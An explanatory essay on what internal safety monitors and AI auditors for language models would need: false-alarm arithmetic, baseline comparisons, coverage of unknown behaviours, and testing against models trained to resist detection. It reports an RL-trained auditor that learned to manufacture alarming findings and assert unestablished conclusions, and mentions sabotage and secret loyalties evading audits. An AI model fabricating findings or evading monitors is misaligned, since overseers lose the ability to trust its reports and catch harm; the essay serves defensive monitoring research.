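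Cammarata gives a more specific reason for optimism. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study a network directly and use AI agents to run many experiments, so understanding it in detail might take far fewer resources. Heimersheim, another interpretability researcher, thinks Cammarata's essay makes valuable contributions but is not yet convinced by its largest claims, and worries that the community vastly overestimates how far the field has advanced.

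Shone and Dunlap's results give both sides some support. Trained classifiers usually beat neurons at detecting a known kind of harmful text, as advocates of simple tools would expect. Neurons were more useful for finding unknown behaviours and explaining failed unlearning, but these uses required only readable neurons and a comparison with an earlier model, far less than a complete account of the network. For now, there is a good case for studying neurons when simple methods leave a specific question unanswered, but a weaker case for making safety plans depend on full reverse-engineering.

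### What a monitor would need

Before anyone relies on an internal monitor, its developers should report how often it misses dangerous behaviour and how often it raises false alarms, at the threshold they intend to use. AUC alone is not enough, because it averages performance over all thresholds.

False alarms matter even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A second check that keeps 90% of the flagged harmful conversations and 1% of the flagged harmless ones would leave 81 and about 100. This is manageable, but it assumes that the second check doesn't tend to flag the same harmless conversations as the first. The two checks together would also miss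 19 harmful conversations.

Audits of whole models need many clean examples for the same reason. An auditor that raised no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a false alarm rate as high as 26%, because an auditor with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need to see no false alarms on about 300 different clean models, and auditing the same ten repeatedly would be a poor substitute.

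An AI auditor also needs to train on models with nothing to find. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for finding concerning or planted behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include models with nothing to find. When these made up half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false positives. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

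Researchers should test a neuron-based monitor on the same cases as simpler methods, such as asking the model, having another model read its output, searching for keywords, or training a probe on the full activations. To show that particular neurons are useful, they should also compare them with random neurons from the same layers. Each method should get the same labelled examples and a similar amount of compute, because a neuron that performs worse than a classifier trained on 10,000 examples may still be the best choice when only ten are available.

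Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. Goldowsky-Dill, a safety researcher, points out that all monitoring becomes much harder when nobody knows what behaviour to look for, and recommends testing monitors on a broad range of real positives. Researchers can imitate this difficulty by leaving entire kinds of behaviour out of a monitor's development. For instance, they can build it with examples of flattery and sabotage, then test it on secret loyalties without adjusting the threshold afterwards.

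The test cases should include models trained to resist detection. Rosu and Wang cite a benchmark on which auditing systems used in practice largely failed against such models, and *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes audits in which automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after each round of training, because a model's representations can drift away from a probe even when nobody trains the model against that probe.
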